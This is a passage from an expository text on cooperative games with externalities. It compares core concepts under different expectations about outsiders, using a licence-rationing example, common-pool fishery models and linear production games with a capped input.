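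The authors admit that such beliefs are somewhat ad hoc and may not match what the outsiders then do. They present them as rules of thumb for firms that cannot work out how the outsiders will respond. That is a fair description when there are many outsiders, but a poor one for B, who can easily see that A and C would gain 20 by staying together.

### The worst and the best structure

A departing group can also assume that the outsiders will form whichever structure in the partition function is worst for the group, or whichever is best. The pessimistic rule resembles alpha, but the outsiders can harm the group only through the way they are grouped, because within a given structure they still pursue their own profit. Gutiérrez and colleagues likewise associate two ordinary games with their partition function for a capped input.

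The more a group expects to earn by leaving, the more it must receive to stay, so more optimistic beliefs can shrink the core but never enlarge it. Abe and Funaki state that the optimistic core is the smallest of all the cores for games with externalities and the pessimistic core is the largest. Kóczy (2019), in *A bizonytalan kifizetésű kooperatív játékok kockázati magja*, a Hungarian paper on cooperative games with uncertain payoffs, finds the same pattern in general terms when players become more conservative about risk.

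The sign of the externality determines whether a departing group does better when the outsiders stay separate or when they merge. With positive externalities, as in the licence example, the singleton expectation is the pessimistic rule and the merged-outsiders expectation is the optimistic one. With negative externalities, the roles are reversed. Chander proves that the merged-outsiders core lies inside the singleton core when externalities are positive, and that the singleton core lies inside the merged-outsiders core when they are negative.

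Abe and Funaki give an example with negative externalities. Five firms sell the same good at prices they choose, and a coalition of $s$ firms can make a unit at a cost of $6 - s$. Customers buy $12 - p$ units at price $p$. The largest coalition takes the whole market, but it can't charge more than the unit cost of its largest rival. If all five firms join together, they have a unit cost of 1, charge 6.5 and earn 30.25, or 6.05 each.

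Suppose three of the firms leave. If the other two merge, they can produce at 4, so the three must charge 4 and earn $8 \times 1 = 8$. If the other two separate, each has a cost of 5, so the three can charge 5 and earn $7 \times 2 = 14$. Four firms that leave earn 21 in either case. None of these amounts reaches the 6.05 per firm from an equal split, and smaller groups do no better, so the equal split is in the core whether the departing firms expect the others to merge or separate. The core is larger if they expect a merger, because three firms can then insist on only 8 rather than 14, whereas in the licence example merged outsiders left the core empty.

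### Outsiders who look after themselves

All the rules so far fix the outsiders' behaviour without asking what would suit them. The recursive core derives it. Kóczy (2002), in *The Core in the Presence of Externalities*, starts from the idea that the firms left behind face the same kind of problem as before, only with fewer players. When $S$ leaves, they play a residual game, whose partition function is

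$$V_S(Q, R) = V(Q,\, R \cup \{S\}),$$

where $R$ is a division of the remaining firms into coalitions and $Q$ is one of these coalitions. If the residual game has a non-empty core, the departing group expects one of the outcomes in it. A game with one player needs no theory, so one can solve the games with two players, then those with three, and so on up to the original game. Huang and Sjöström published a closely related solution in 2003, the r-core.

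For the licence example it is enough to work out what each remaining pair would do:

| Firm that leaves | Other two, apart | Other two, together | What they do | The leaver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 120 | Either | 120 or 180 |
| B | 160 | 180 | Stay together | 120 |
| C | 200 | 180 | Split up | 40 |

B can count on 120 and C on 40. If A leaves, B and C are indifferent between forming a coalition and staying separate, so both structures are in the core of the residual game. A gets 180 or 120, depending on which one they choose.

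Kóczy (2015), in *Stationary consistent equilibrium coalition structures constitute the recursive core*, uses a cautious definition, in which a group leaves only if it gains under every outcome in the residual core. A then stays if it gets at least 120. The three firms' claims add up to 280, less than the 300 available, so an agreement is possible. B must get exactly 120, because it won't accept less and A and C can always make 180 without it. A gets between 120 and 140, and C gets the rest of the 180, between 40 and 60. The division (150, 90, 60), which was stable under the singleton expectation, is no longer stable because B would leave.

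B's 120 is what it earns by making 30 units itself. So under the full agreement, A pays C between 40 and 60 to stay idle, and B neither pays nor receives anything. The recursive core can also include outcomes for other coalition structures. Here it includes the same payoffs with A and C as a pair and B outside, so B is equally well off whether or not it signs.

If A is optimistic instead and expects 180, the claims add up to 340 and no agreement is stable. Kóczy's 2002 paper presents the recursive approach as less sensitive to behavioural assumptions than earlier ones, and the approach does remove the guesswork about B and C. But its result can be very sensitive to the data, in this case to a five percent change in the margin of C, a firm that won't produce anything. If C earns 1.9 per licence instead of 2, B and C make 118 apart and 120 together, so they merge when A leaves, and the core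 is empty. If C earns 2.1, they make 122 apart, so they separate, and the core is non-empty.

If the residual game has an empty core, the departing group must consider every possible arrangement of the outsiders, though the arrangement may not matter. In one of Kóczy's examples, four players earn 8 together, and three earn 5. Any pair earns 4 and any single player earns 1, however the others are grouped. If one player leaves, the other three cannot settle, because whichever pair forms, the player left out can offer one of its members a better deal. But the player who left gets 1 however they group themselves, so nobody getting 2 from an equal split wants to leave, and that split is stable.

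Kóczy also supports the recursive core with a bargaining model. Players take turns proposing coalitions and a division of their proceeds, and when everyone in a proposal accepts, those coalitions form and leave the game. If players' strategies do not depend on time and players pursue only guaranteed profits, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the recursive core. Kóczy has to weaken the usual equilibrium requirement, so that players must behave consistently only in the parts of the game that a profitable deviation could reach. Under the usual requirement, one small residual game without a solution would rule out an equilibrium in the whole game.

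### Outsiders who have not reacted yet

Abe and Funaki's projective expectation describes the coalitions just after a group leaves, before anyone else moves. The remaining members of each coalition stay together. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 form one coalition and players 3, 4 and 5 another. If players 2 and 3 leave to form a pair, player 1 is alone and players 4 and 5 remain together.

For the grand coalition this is the same as the merged-outsiders expectation, so no division is stable in the licence example. But Abe and Funaki define a projective core for every structure, with each coalition sharing only its own worth, and two of the partial agreements pass:

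- With A and C together and B outside, B earns 120, A gets 120 to 140 and C gets the rest of 180.
- With B and C together and A outside, the only stable payoffs are 180 for A, 80 for B and 40 for C.

The other two structures fail. If all three are apart, A and C gain by merging. If A and B are together, they earn 180 in total, less than the 120 and 80 they could earn by separating.

The partnership of B and C shows how short-sighted this test is. B gets 80 in it and would still earn 80 after leaving, because A and C would at first be on their own. But A and C would then gain 20 by forming a pair, and B's profit would rise to 120. The recursive core excludes the partnership for this reason. Abe and Funaki call their own rule the most myopic.

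In symmetric games the projective core is often empty. If a large coalition earns more per member than a smaller one in the same structure, the smaller one can recruit enough of the large one's members to form a new coalition of the same size, and such deviations can cycle. For example, a pair can recruit two members of a coalition of four, and the new group of four earns what the old one did. Its members together earned less before, because two of them came from the poorer pair, so all four can gain.

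With three or more players, the common-pool game of Funaki and Yamato, a model of open access, has no projective core for any structure, but for a different reason. Every coalition in a structure earns the same amount regardless of size, and the total falls as the number of coalitions rises, so players in any structure other than the grand coalition could earn more by all merging. The grand coalition is not stable either, because a player who leaves it to act alone earns more than an equal share of its worth.

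### Choosing a rule by its properties

In *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games*, Bloch and van den Nouweland (2014) list properties that a rule for forming expectations should have and prove which rules have them, rather than defending one belief with a story about how the other players would react. Their main condition, subset consistency, roughly requires a departing group and any part of it to make the same prediction about the players outside the group. Suppose A and B, thinking of leaving a larger agreement together, expect C and D to stay partners. If A then thinks of leaving alone, it should also expect C and D to stay partners.

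If predictions must also respond to how the players who stay behind were originally grouped, only the projective rule remains. If predictions must instead be independent of the original structure, each remaining rule fixes a grouping of all the players in advance, and a departing group expects the outsiders to follow that grouping. The singleton and merged-outsiders expectations are both rules of this kind, so subset consistency does not favor either one over the other.

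The pessimistic rule is the only one that generates superadditive TU games, and it can do so only where merging never lowers the combined payoff of the merging groups in the partition function. In the licence example A and B lose by merging, so even the pessimistic game is not superadditive.

Bloch and van den Nouweland conclude that the projection core and the pessimistic core are the natural candidates for studying stability. For the three licence firms under the full agreement, the pessimistic core contains (150, 90, 60) and many other divisions, but the projection core is empty.

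## Open access: worth set by competition between groups

In the licence example, a supplier's rule decided how much each group could use. An open-access resource has no such rule, so each group takes as much as it finds profitable, and its worth depends on how much the others take at the same time. Funaki and Yamato (1999) built a partition function from this competition in *The core of an economy with a common pool resource* to find out whether fishermen who can negotiate freely would escape the overuse that Garrett Hardin (1968) called the tragedy of the commons.

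### Effort on a common lake

Identical firms fish a lake that none of them owns. Call their total effort $x$, measured in boat-days for instance. The catch $f(x)$ rises with effort, but each extra boat-day adds less than the one before. All boat-days are equally productive, so each firm's part of the catch equals its part of the effort. Fish sell at a price of 1 and a unit of effort costs $q$, which is less than the very first unit brings in. A coalition $S$ that puts in $x_S$ units earns

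$$x_S\left(\frac{f(x)}{x} - q\right).$$

Each coalition chooses $x_S$ to make this income as large as possible, given what the other coalitions do. Write $a(x) = f(x)/x$ for the average catch per unit of effort. An extra unit earns the coalition $a(x) - q$, but it also lowers the average catch on the $x_S$ units the coalition already has on the lake. The coalition stops adding effort when gain and loss balance:

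$$a(x) - q = -x_S\, a'(x).$$

Since $a(x)$, its slope and $q$ are the same for everyone, every coalition must choose the same $x_S$. Adding up these equations for $k$ coalitions, and using $x\,a'(x) = f'(x) - f(x)/x$, gives the equilibrium condition

$$f'(x) + (k-1)\frac{f(x)}{x} = kq.$$

Funaki and Yamato prove that exactly one total effort satisfies this condition. That total depends on the number of coalitions, not on who belongs to which, so a coalition of ten firms counts as one competitor and earns the same as a single firm fishing next to it. Size brings no advantage because a lone firm can expand as much as it likes at constant cost.

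With one coalition the condition becomes $f'(x) = q$, so the last unit of effort adds just enough to cover its cost, and total income is at its highest. As $k$ grows, the average catch gets more weight relative to the marginal catch, and effort approaches the level at which the average catch just covers the cost. Funaki and Yamato show that with more coalitions total effort rises, total income falls, and any coalition whose membership has not changed earns less.

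Take three firms, $f(x) = 24x - x^2$ and $q = 12$. (The formula makes sense up to 12 units of effort, which nobody has reason to exceed.) The condition gives $x = 12k/(k+1)$:

| Coalitions | Total effort | Catch | Cost of effort | Worth of each coalition | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 108 | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 128 | 96 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 9 | 135 | 108 | 9 | 27 |

When the three firms fish separately, the last units of effort add about 6 each to the catch and cost 12.

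### Harm from effort, benefit from mergers

Funaki and Yamato call the externality on the lake negative because each firm's effort harms the others. In partition function terms, the same game has positive externalities because a merger helps the firms outside it. The two statements are compatible. Suppose all three firms fish separately and A adds a little effort. Per unit added, A earns 3 and loses 3 on its existing effort, so it breaks even, while B and C lose 6 in total. If B and C merge, they take into account the harm they do to each other and fish less, which also reduces the harm to A.

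The merger lowers B and C's combined income from 18 to 16, while A's rises from 9 to 16. B and C cut their combined effort from 6 units to 4, and A raises its own from 3 to 4. If A had stayed at 3, B and C would have chosen 4.5 units and earned 20.25, so A's reaction turns a small gain into a loss. Total income still rises from 27 to 32. *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (2021) also finds that cooperation by only some users of a commons raises collective wealth. As in the licence example, A can't compensate B and C from outside their coalition.

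A merger of some of the firms on this lake pays only if it includes nearly all of them. Each coalition earns $144/(k+1)^2$, so $m$ out of $n$ firms gain by merging only if

$$(n+1)^2 > m\,(n-m+2)^2.$$

If eight of ten firms merge, their joint earnings fall from 9.5 to 9, but if nine merge, their joint earnings rise from 10.7 to 16. Whether a merger causes a loss also depends on the catch function. If $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$, two of three firms gain by merging, though only by about one percent.

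### When all the firms can agree

On the lake, a firm that leaves a full agreement does best if the others stay together and worst if they all fish alone, whatever the exact shape of $f$. Funaki and Yamato prove one theorem for each of these two expectations. Multiplying the equilibrium condition by $x$ and rearranging shows that with $k$ coalitions each has a worth of

$$\frac{g(x_k)}{k^2}, \qquad g(x) = f(x) - x f'(x),$$

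where $x_k$ is the total effort. The function $g$ increases with effort because the returns to effort fall. On the example lake $g(x) = x^2$, so each coalition earns the square of its own effort.

If firms are pessimistic, an equal division of the full income is always in the core. A group of $s$ firms that leaves expects to be one of $n - s + 1$ coalitions, and so to receive $1/(n-s+1)$ of a total that is smaller than before. Under equal division it has $s/n$ of the larger total. The second fraction is at least as big as the first, because

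$$s(n-s+1) - n = (s-1)(n-s) \ge 0.$$

If firms are optimistic and there are at least four of them, the core is empty. With identical firms, a non-empty core must contain the equal division, because averaging a core division over all permutations of the firms gives another core division. We therefore only need to show that a firm would leave when each gets $g(x_1)/n$. A firm that leaves alone expects $g(x_2)/4$. Effort is higher with two coalitions than with one, so $g(x_2) > g(x_1)$, and therefore $g(x_2)/4 > g(x_1)/n$ whenever $n \geq 4$.

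Two firms can always agree, since neither has any outsiders to speculate about. With three, the optimistic core is non-empty only if $g(x_2)$ is at most one third larger than $g(x_1)$. In Funaki and Yamato's examples, the core is empty for $f(x) = x^{0.5}$ and non-empty for $f(x) = x^{0.2}$. For functions of this type, the core is non-empty when the exponent is at most about 0.22, whatever the cost of effort. With a low exponent the catch hardly responds to effort, so the groups spend much of a nearly fixed amount competing for shares of it, which makes leaving less attractive.

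On the example lake, equal division gives each firm 12. A firm that leaves earns 9 if the other two fish separately and 16 if they merge. The pessimistic core therefore contains every division that gives each firm at least 9, including the equal split, and the optimistic core is empty. If each firm puts a probability $p$ on the other two merging after it leaves, it must get at least $9 + 7p$ to stay. The agreement can hold if $p$ is at most $3/7$.

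### Which expectation would be right

Funaki and Yamato conclude that the tragedy could still be avoided if something turned the firms from optimists into pessimists. They leave open how firms form such expectations, but they consider the case where the leavers and the outsiders each choose their own grouping to maximise their joint income. They state that this always produces the optimistic worth, but it does not on the example lake. When A leaves, B and C earn a total of 18 apart but 16 together, so they split up and A gets 9. A therefore loses 3 by leaving, and the equal division is stable after all.

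With $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and a cost of 0.5, the statement holds. Each of the three firms would earn 0.167 under a full agreement. If one leaves, the other two do slightly better by staying together than by splitting up, and the leaver gets 0.188. The optimist is therefore right, and the agreement breaks down.

Kóczy (2002), in *A Note on Funaki and Yamato's Tragedy of the Commons*, criticised the two expectations as extreme and instead applied the recursive core, in which the firms left behind must themselves settle on something stable. In his example, four firms share a lake with $f(x) = x^{0.2}$ and a cost of 0.5. A full agreement gives each firm 0.159. A firm that leaves gets 0.209 if the other three stay together, with 0.070 each. They do stay together, because if one of them also left, the last two would separate (0.056 each) rather than remain a pair (0.049 each), and the second leaver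 would get only 0.056. The full agreement is therefore unstable, since a firm gains by leaving it. When one does, effort on the lake almost quadruples and total income falls by about a third.

Four firms on the example lake behave differently. They would get 9 each under a full agreement. When one leaves, the other three could earn 16 together but 17.3 by fishing separately. If two of them stayed together while the third fished alone, the pair would have only 9 to share and would break up. So all three fish separately, and the firm that left earns 5.8.

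Kóczy tried two other families of catch functions. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, the full agreement is stable with three firms if the cost of effort is below 0.213, and with four if it is below 0.475. It is never stable with five. For the other family, the agreement is stable only if effort is expensive enough. He found no general pattern, and larger games took too much computation. In the games he computed, the optimistic and pessimistic versions of his core differ only for some games with five firms. The simulations suggest that the biology of the stock and the cost of fishing matter much more than whether the firms are optimists, while the two theorems would suggest the opposite.

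### The same game as a cartel

If we read effort as output, the average catch $a(x)$ as the price and $q$ as the unit cost, then $x_S(a(x) - q)$ is the profit of a firm in Cournot competition, where firms compete by choosing quantities, as in the cartel example in the second section. The lake has the same profit formula, but the gap between price and cost at zero output is 12 instead of 60. Abe and Funaki put both games in one class, in which the number of coalitions alone determines what each coalition earns. The games differ in their effect on buyers. A cartel raises the price by restricting output, but Funaki and Yamato hold the price of fish fixed, so less fishing on the lake does not raise the price.

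Results on cartels therefore apply to lakes with the matching catch function. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's threshold of 12 firms for a non-empty core is harder to apply to lakes, because their rule makes the probability of a structure grow exponentially with the outsiders' joint profit. They used a price gap of 1, which makes all profits 144 times smaller than on the example lake. With those profits, a firm that leaves a group of three believes with a probability of 0.50 that the other two will merge. This is more than $3/7$, so the core is empty. With the lake's own figures, the same rule gives a probability of 0.12 and a non-empty core. Only the unit of account differs between the two calculations, so the threshold of 12 is of little use for any particular lake.

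Their other results are more useful here. The number of firms needed for a non-empty core depends heavily on the curvature of demand. If quantity sold is $1 - p^b$ at price $p$, 3 firms are enough for $b = 0.5$, but 205 are needed for $b = 2$. On a lake, changing this curvature corresponds to changing how fast the average catch falls as effort increases. They also prove that, for linear or concave demand, the core never shrinks when beliefs shift towards more separate outsiders, and this result does not depend on units.

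### Unequal firms, limited boats and more than one season

The model assumes identical firms. Let the costs per unit of effort instead be 10 for A, 12 for B and 14 for C. A coalition then uses only its cheapest member's boats:

| Coalition structure | Worth of each coalition |
|---|---|
| A, B and C apart | A 25, B 9, C 1 |
| A and B together, C alone | A and B 36, C 4 |
| A and C together, B alone | A and C 28.4, B 11.1 |
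| B and C together, A alone | B and C 11.1, A 28.4 |
| All together | 49 |

A moderate difference in cost changes both results for the identical firms. The average cost is still 12 and the separate firms still put in 9 units of effort in total, but every merger is now profitable because it moves effort to a cheaper boat. The optimistic core is no longer empty. Even if each firm expects the other two to stay together, they can settle on 32 for A, 12 for B and 5 for C, with A doing all the fishing and paying the others to stay ashore. Equal division fails because it gives A about 16, and A can earn 25 alone.

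With unequal firms, the partition function is defined only if the competition between groups still has a single outcome. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Joint Production Games and Share Functions*, show that it does under fairly general conditions. For any total effort, they work out the share that each user would be willing to supply. Each share shrinks as the total grows, so the shares add up to one at only one total. In the example above, that total is 9 units, of which A supplies 5, B supplies 3 and C supplies 1.

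Firms in the model can also expand without limit. Suppose instead that in the original example, with equal costs of 12, each firm has boats for only 3 units. Nothing changes when all three fish separately. If B and C merge, though, A can't respond by fishing more. B and C put in 4.5 units and earn 20.25, so their merger has become profitable, and A earns 13.5. The full agreement then breaks down, because a firm that leaves can count on the other two staying together and earn 13.5 instead of its share of 12.

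The lake model is also static, so heavy fishing this year does not reduce next year's stock. In a dynamic model it does, and a firm that breaks an agreement may go unnoticed for a while. *Counteracting the tragedy of the commons in an imperfect world* (2024) studies how long a breach can go undetected in such a setting before the agreement stops being self-enforcing. Surprisingly, the agreement is more stable with more players. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) reviews the wider field, from static optimisation to dynamic models.

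### Later models with coalitions

Other researchers have since applied the partition function to common resources. *Cooperation in problems of common-pool resources* (Sánchez-Pérez, 2023) returns to the question of whether users can agree to form a coalition that coordinates how much they take. It derives how much a coalition takes in total in response to the users outside it, turns each such problem into a game with externalities, and studies that game's core.

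Ordaz, in *On the Complex Management of Common-Pool Resources*, gives each user a fixed stock of effort to divide between the resource and some other use. With a quadratic catch function, every coalition earns

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{b\,(k+1)^2}$$

from the resource, where $\alpha$ is the net return on the first unit of effort and $b$ is the rate at which the average catch falls. Setting $\alpha = 12$ and $b = 1$ gives the worths on the example lake. The formula holds only if the users' stocks are large enough. Ordaz also works out a case with nine users, who would gain 36 each from full cooperation. If five of them form a coalition and the other four stay single, each of the five groups earns 36, which is 7.2 per member of the coalition. A member who leaves then earns 26.4, and the remaining four are down to 6.6 each.

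Equal division among all nine is in the core if those who leave expect the others to split up, as the pessimistic theorem requires. But many real groups of users cooperate only partly. Ordaz Cuevas (2021), in *Writings on Commons, Common-Pool Resources, Public Goods, and Cooperation*, concludes that the partition function explains full cooperation but does poorly at explaining partial cooperation. Binding agreements may also matter less than the theory assumes. Ordaz Cuevas cites laboratory experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which people who could talk to one another got markedly better results, even when they could not punish those who took too much.

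### Partnerships that share revenue and not costs

So far every coalition has had to control its members' effort. Heintzelman, Salant and Schott (2008), in *Putting Free-Riding to Work*, propose partnerships that don't. Each firm joins a partnership, decides for itself how much to fish, pays its own costs, and receives an equal share of the partnership's revenue. Because members keep only part of the revenue from their own catch, they fish less. On an overfished lake, the right number of partnerships makes this reduction offset the overfishing exactly.

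With $N$ firms in $n$ partnerships, total effort satisfies

$$n\,a(x) + x\,a'(x) = Nq.$$

The condition for $n$ coalitions is the same except that it has $nq$ on the right. Effort depends only on the number of partnerships, and it rises with that number, as a laboratory experiment has confirmed. If $x^*$ is the effort that maximises total income, the best number of partnerships is

$$n^* = 1 + \frac{q(N-1)}{a(x^*)}.$$

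Their example has twelve firms with a cost of 3. They describe it as an industry with a falling price, but it can equally stand for a lake where the average catch is $19 - x$:

| Arrangement | Total effort | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve firms on their own | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Four coalitions that each maximise joint income | 12.8 | 41.0 |
| Six partnerships of two | 11.1 | 54.1 |
| Four partnerships of three | 8 | 64 |

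With four partnerships, each has 2 units of effort on the lake and the average catch is 11. When one member adds effort, the partnership's revenue rises at a rate of 9 per unit, which is the average catch of 11 minus a loss of 2 on the partnership's existing units. The member keeps a third of this, or 3, which equals the cost of the effort. The lake's total catch also rises at a rate of 3, so the member's return matches the lake's. Pooling revenue already works as a side payment, so no firm has to pay another to stay ashore.

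The partnerships are vulnerable because a partner can earn more by fishing alone. A partner earns 5.3 here, but one that left and faced the same cost of 3 would earn about 38 while the other partnerships cut back their fishing. Heintzelman and colleagues therefore rely on some advantage of teamwork to keep the partnerships together. The four partnerships hold if a lone fisherman needs at least about 2.5 times as much effort as a team to do the same work. If he needs only 1.8 times as much, the four partnerships break up, but six partnerships of two survive and still triple the income the firms earn separately. A contract that bars departing partners from competing would also keep the partnerships together.

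Partners who can observe one another's effort can also divide some of their revenue according to effort and the rest equally. In the example, a single partnership of all twelve firms reaches the full 64 if it divides three elevenths of its revenue by effort. This removes the competing groups but requires monitoring every firm.

Fishermen in Japan had already adopted something like this. The 1988 census counted 147 groups that pooled fishing income. When Platteau and Seki interviewed skippers in the glass-shrimp fishery, the skippers said they pooled mainly to avoid crowding at the best spots, and none gave steadier incomes as a reason. Some also believed that fishing less raised the price, and price data supported this.

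Heintzelman and colleagues worry about the price effect, because partnerships can restrict output as a cartel does. Firms that split into the right number of revenue-sharing partnerships can hold output at the monopoly level without threatening a price war, because no partner gains by producing more. Heintzelman and colleagues name law firms, medical practices and consultancies as industries organised this way, where prices could approach the monopoly level even though the partnerships compete.

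## A capped input: worth set by the supplier's rationing rule

In the lake example, each group of firms took as much as it found profitable. When a supplier or regulator controls a fixed amount of the input, groups can ask for any amount, but the supplier or regulator decides what each one gets. Gutiérrez and colleagues built a general model of this case, in which firms also have their own resources and can gain by pooling them. The licence example is a small instance of this model.

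### Production with an input the firms must buy

Each firm $i$ owns a bundle of resources $b^i$, such as machines and labour. All firms have the same technology. One unit of product $j$ sells at a fixed price $p_j$, uses $a_j$ units of the capped input, and uses fixed amounts of the firms' own resources, which form column $j$ of a matrix $A$. The capped input costs $c$ per unit, and the supplier has $r$ units. A coalition $S$ pools its members' bundles into $b^S$. With $z$ units of the capped input, its best production plan $x$ earns

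$$\pi(S; z) = \max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_j p_j x_j - cz \quad \text{subject to} \quad A x \le b^S, \quad \sum_j a_j x_j \le z.$$

This is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear limits. The coalition's demand $d_S$ is the smallest $z$ at which $\pi(S; z)$ reaches its maximum, which is the amount the coalition would buy if the supplier never ran out.

Pooling can reduce firms' demand for the capped input. In one of Gutiérrez and colleagues' examples, two firms can make three products. Each unit of the first two products needs 2 units of the capped input and earns a profit of 2. Each unit of the third needs only 1 unit of the input and earns 7, but it also takes one unit of each of the firms' two own resources. Firm 1 has 4 units of the first resource and 1 of the second, and firm 2 has the reverse. Alone, each firm can make only one unit of the third product. It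 also makes 3 units of one of the others, so it asks for 7 units of the input and earns 13. Together, the firms make 5 units of the third product, ask for 5 units of the input instead of 14, and earn 35 instead of 26.

Let $z_S(P)$ be the amount that the supplier allots to $S$ when the coalition structure is $P$. It never exceeds $d_S$, and the allotments add up to at most $r$. The partition function is then

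$$V(S, P) = \pi(S;\, z_S(P)).$$

Outsiders can affect a coalition only through $z_S(P)$. The grand coalition always earns at least as much as the separate coalitions earn in total, because it can run all their production plans with the same resources.

### When the cap creates no externality

If the coalitions' total demand is at most $r$ in every structure, each coalition always gets what it asks for, whoever else has merged, and the partition function reduces to a characteristic function. The same happens if total demand exceeds $r$ only when the grand coalition forms, because the grand coalition has no outsiders and the supplier can still serve every smaller coalition in full. In the licence example, total demand is 90 licences in all five structures and only 60 are available, so neither condition holds and the rationing rule matters.

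### Paying firms for what they bring

Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, studied firms that pool resources under a common linear technology, without a capped input. He found a core division in which each firm receives the value of its own resources at shadow prices. A resource's shadow price is what one more unit would add to the joint profit. Bardarson later used this division for the two-nation fishery.

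The stability of the payments follows from linear programming duality. Shadow prices minimize the total value of the grand coalition's resources, subject to the condition that the inputs for one unit of any product cost at least what the product sells for. This condition doesn't depend on who owns the resources, so no coalition can earn more from its resources than they are worth at these prices. Every coalition therefore receives at least what it could earn alone. The value of the grand coalition's resources equals its profit, so the payments add up to that profit.

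Gutiérrez and colleagues extend this to the capped input when the grand coalition's demand is at most $r$. The division is then in the core even if every departing coalition expects the supplier to meet its demand in full. In the two-firm example with a cap of 5, the separate firms would together ask for 14 units, but the merged firm asks for only 5, which is within the cap. The shadow prices of the two resources add up to 7, and each lies between 2 and 5. At 3.5 each, both firms get 17.5. At 2 and 5, firm 1 gets 13, which is what it could earn alone if the supplier met its full demand, and firm 2 gets 22. How the supplier would ration separate firms makes no difference here, because the merger ends the shortage.

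### Guessing the ration

If even the grand coalition wants more than $r$, the firms' beliefs about the supplier matter. Gutiérrez and colleagues assume that the firms do not know the rationing rule. They describe the firms' expectations by a resource game $R$, where $R(S)$ is the input coalition $S$ expects to get if it applies separately. Coalition $S$ then expects to earn $\pi(S; R(S))$, which defines an ordinary TU game.

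They prove that this profit game has a non-empty core whenever the resource game does. Suppose the firms can divide the $r$ units into rations $u_i$ so that every coalition's rations add up to at least $R(S)$. Then the payments

$$x_i = b^i \cdot y + u_i\,(y_0 - c)$$

are in the core, where $y$ contains the shadow prices of the firms' own resources and $y_0$ is the shadow price of the capped input. Each firm is credited with its own bundle, as in Owen's division, and with its ration at the margin between what the input is worth and what it costs. So if the firms can agree on how to split the input, they can also agree on how to split the profit.

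The optimistic and pessimistic resource games are the two extremes:

$$R^{opt}(S) = \min\{d_S,\, r\}, \qquad R^{pes}(S) = \min\Bigl\{d_S,\ \min_{P \ni S}\ \max\bigl(r - \textstyle\sum_{T \in P,\, T \ne S} d_T,\ 0\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

An optimistic coalition expects to be first in the queue, while a pessimistic one expects to be last and expects the other firms to group themselves in the way that leaves it the least.

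In the licence example, each optimistic firm expects to get 30 licences, as it does under the merged-outsiders expectation, so the core is empty. Optimism does not always empty the core. If the supplier in the two-firm example has only 4 units, each firm may expect to get all 4 and earn 10, but together they earn 28, so they can still agree. Gutiérrez and colleagues found no general result for optimistic firms when the grand coalition runs short of the input.

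The pessimistic game leads to the theory of bankruptcy, which studies how to divide an estate that is too small for all the claims on it. Barry O'Neill's 1982 model turns such a problem into a TU game, which *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) defines for an estate $E$ and claims $d_i$. The worth of a coalition is whatever is left after the outsiders have received their claims in full:

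$$w(S) = \max\Bigl\{E - \sum_{i \notin S} d_i,\ 0\Bigr\}.$$

These games always have a non-empty core. If no claimant gets more than it claims, those outside a coalition $S$ get at most the sum of their claims, so $S$ gets at least $w(S)$. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) lists applications to insolvent companies, water shortages and university budgets.

With $E = r$ and the firms' separate demands as claims, a pessimistic coalition never expects more than $w(S)$, because one of the groupings it considers has the outsiders applying separately. Any rationing in the core of the bankruptcy game therefore satisfies the pessimistic coalitions too. This argument requires the separate demands to add up to at least $r$, as in any bankruptcy problem. If they do, and the grand coalition runs short, the pessimistic core is never empty.

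The three licence firms satisfy the condition because together they ask for 90 licences. A pessimistic firm acting alone expects no licences, because the other two can use all 60, and a pair expects 30. The core then contains any division that gives A and B at least 180, A and C at least 180, and B and C at least 120, including an equal split of 100 each. This pessimism makes agreement easy, but it is hard to justify if the supplier always gives a lone applicant at least 20 licences.

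### A cap of 10 and a demand of 10⅓

When the separate demands add up to less than $r$ but the grand coalition wants more, the core can be empty whatever the firms expect. Gutiérrez and colleagues show this with three firms whose own resources complement each other. The cap is 10:

| Coalition | Demand for the capped input | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Firm 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Firm 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
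| 1 and 2 | 7.33 | 22 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.33 | 13 |
| 2 and 3 | 8.4 | 25.2 |
| All three | 10.33, receives 10 | 30 |

The firms' demand for the input fits under the cap in every structure except the grand coalition, so there are no externalities. The test from the first section allows the pairs' worths to add up to at most 60, twice the grand coalition's worth, but they add up to 60.2. So however the firms divide the grand coalition's worth, some pair gains by leaving.

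The firms are short of the input by only a third of a unit. Without the cap, they would earn 31 together, and Owen's division would give them 4, 18 and 9. With the input capped at 10 units, the profit falls by 1, and the firms no longer use all of the one resource that had limited production. Its shadow price drops to zero, like those of the other two resources. All the profit is now attributable to the capped input, at 3 per unit, and no firm owns any of that input. The firms could agree again if the cap were 10.04 units.

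Gutiérrez and colleagues respond with a weaker notion of stability for whole coalition structures. A structure is partitionally stable if each coalition in it has a non-empty core and merging any of them would produce a coalition with an empty core. If only the grand coalition runs short and its core is empty, the partitionally stable structures are exactly those in which one firm stays out and all the others cooperate. With three firms there are three such structures, in which the firms earn totals of 24.4, 25 and 29.2.

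The definition covers mergers but not regrouping. If firms 1 and 2 cooperate and firm 3 is alone, firm 1 must get at least 4, so firm 2 gets at most 18, and firm 3 gets 2.4. Firms 2 and 3 could then form a pair and earn 25.2 instead of at most 20.4. The other two structures have the same weakness, so we cannot use partitional stability to predict where the firms would settle.

*On horizontal cooperation in linear production processes with a supplier* (Gutiérrez, Llorca and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the model, drops the requirement that everyone join. It picks a stable coalition that would become unstable if it grew, then repeats this among the remaining firms until none are left. With pessimistic expectations, the total input these coalitions count on never exceeds the cap, so the supplier can deliver all of it. The paper also proves that the pessimistic core is never empty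 when the firms are identical. In that case, an equal share of the input is enough to satisfy every coalition.

### Side payments as licence purchases

The shadow-price formula gives a concrete meaning to side payments in the licence example. Treat each firm's plant as a resource of its own kind with 30 units of capacity, and credit each firm with 20 licences. If a licence is worth $y$, a unit of A's capacity is worth $6 - y$ and a unit of B's is worth $4 - y$. C's capacity is worth nothing, because C stands idle. These values add up to the joint profit of 300 for any $y$ between 2 and 4, and the payoffs are

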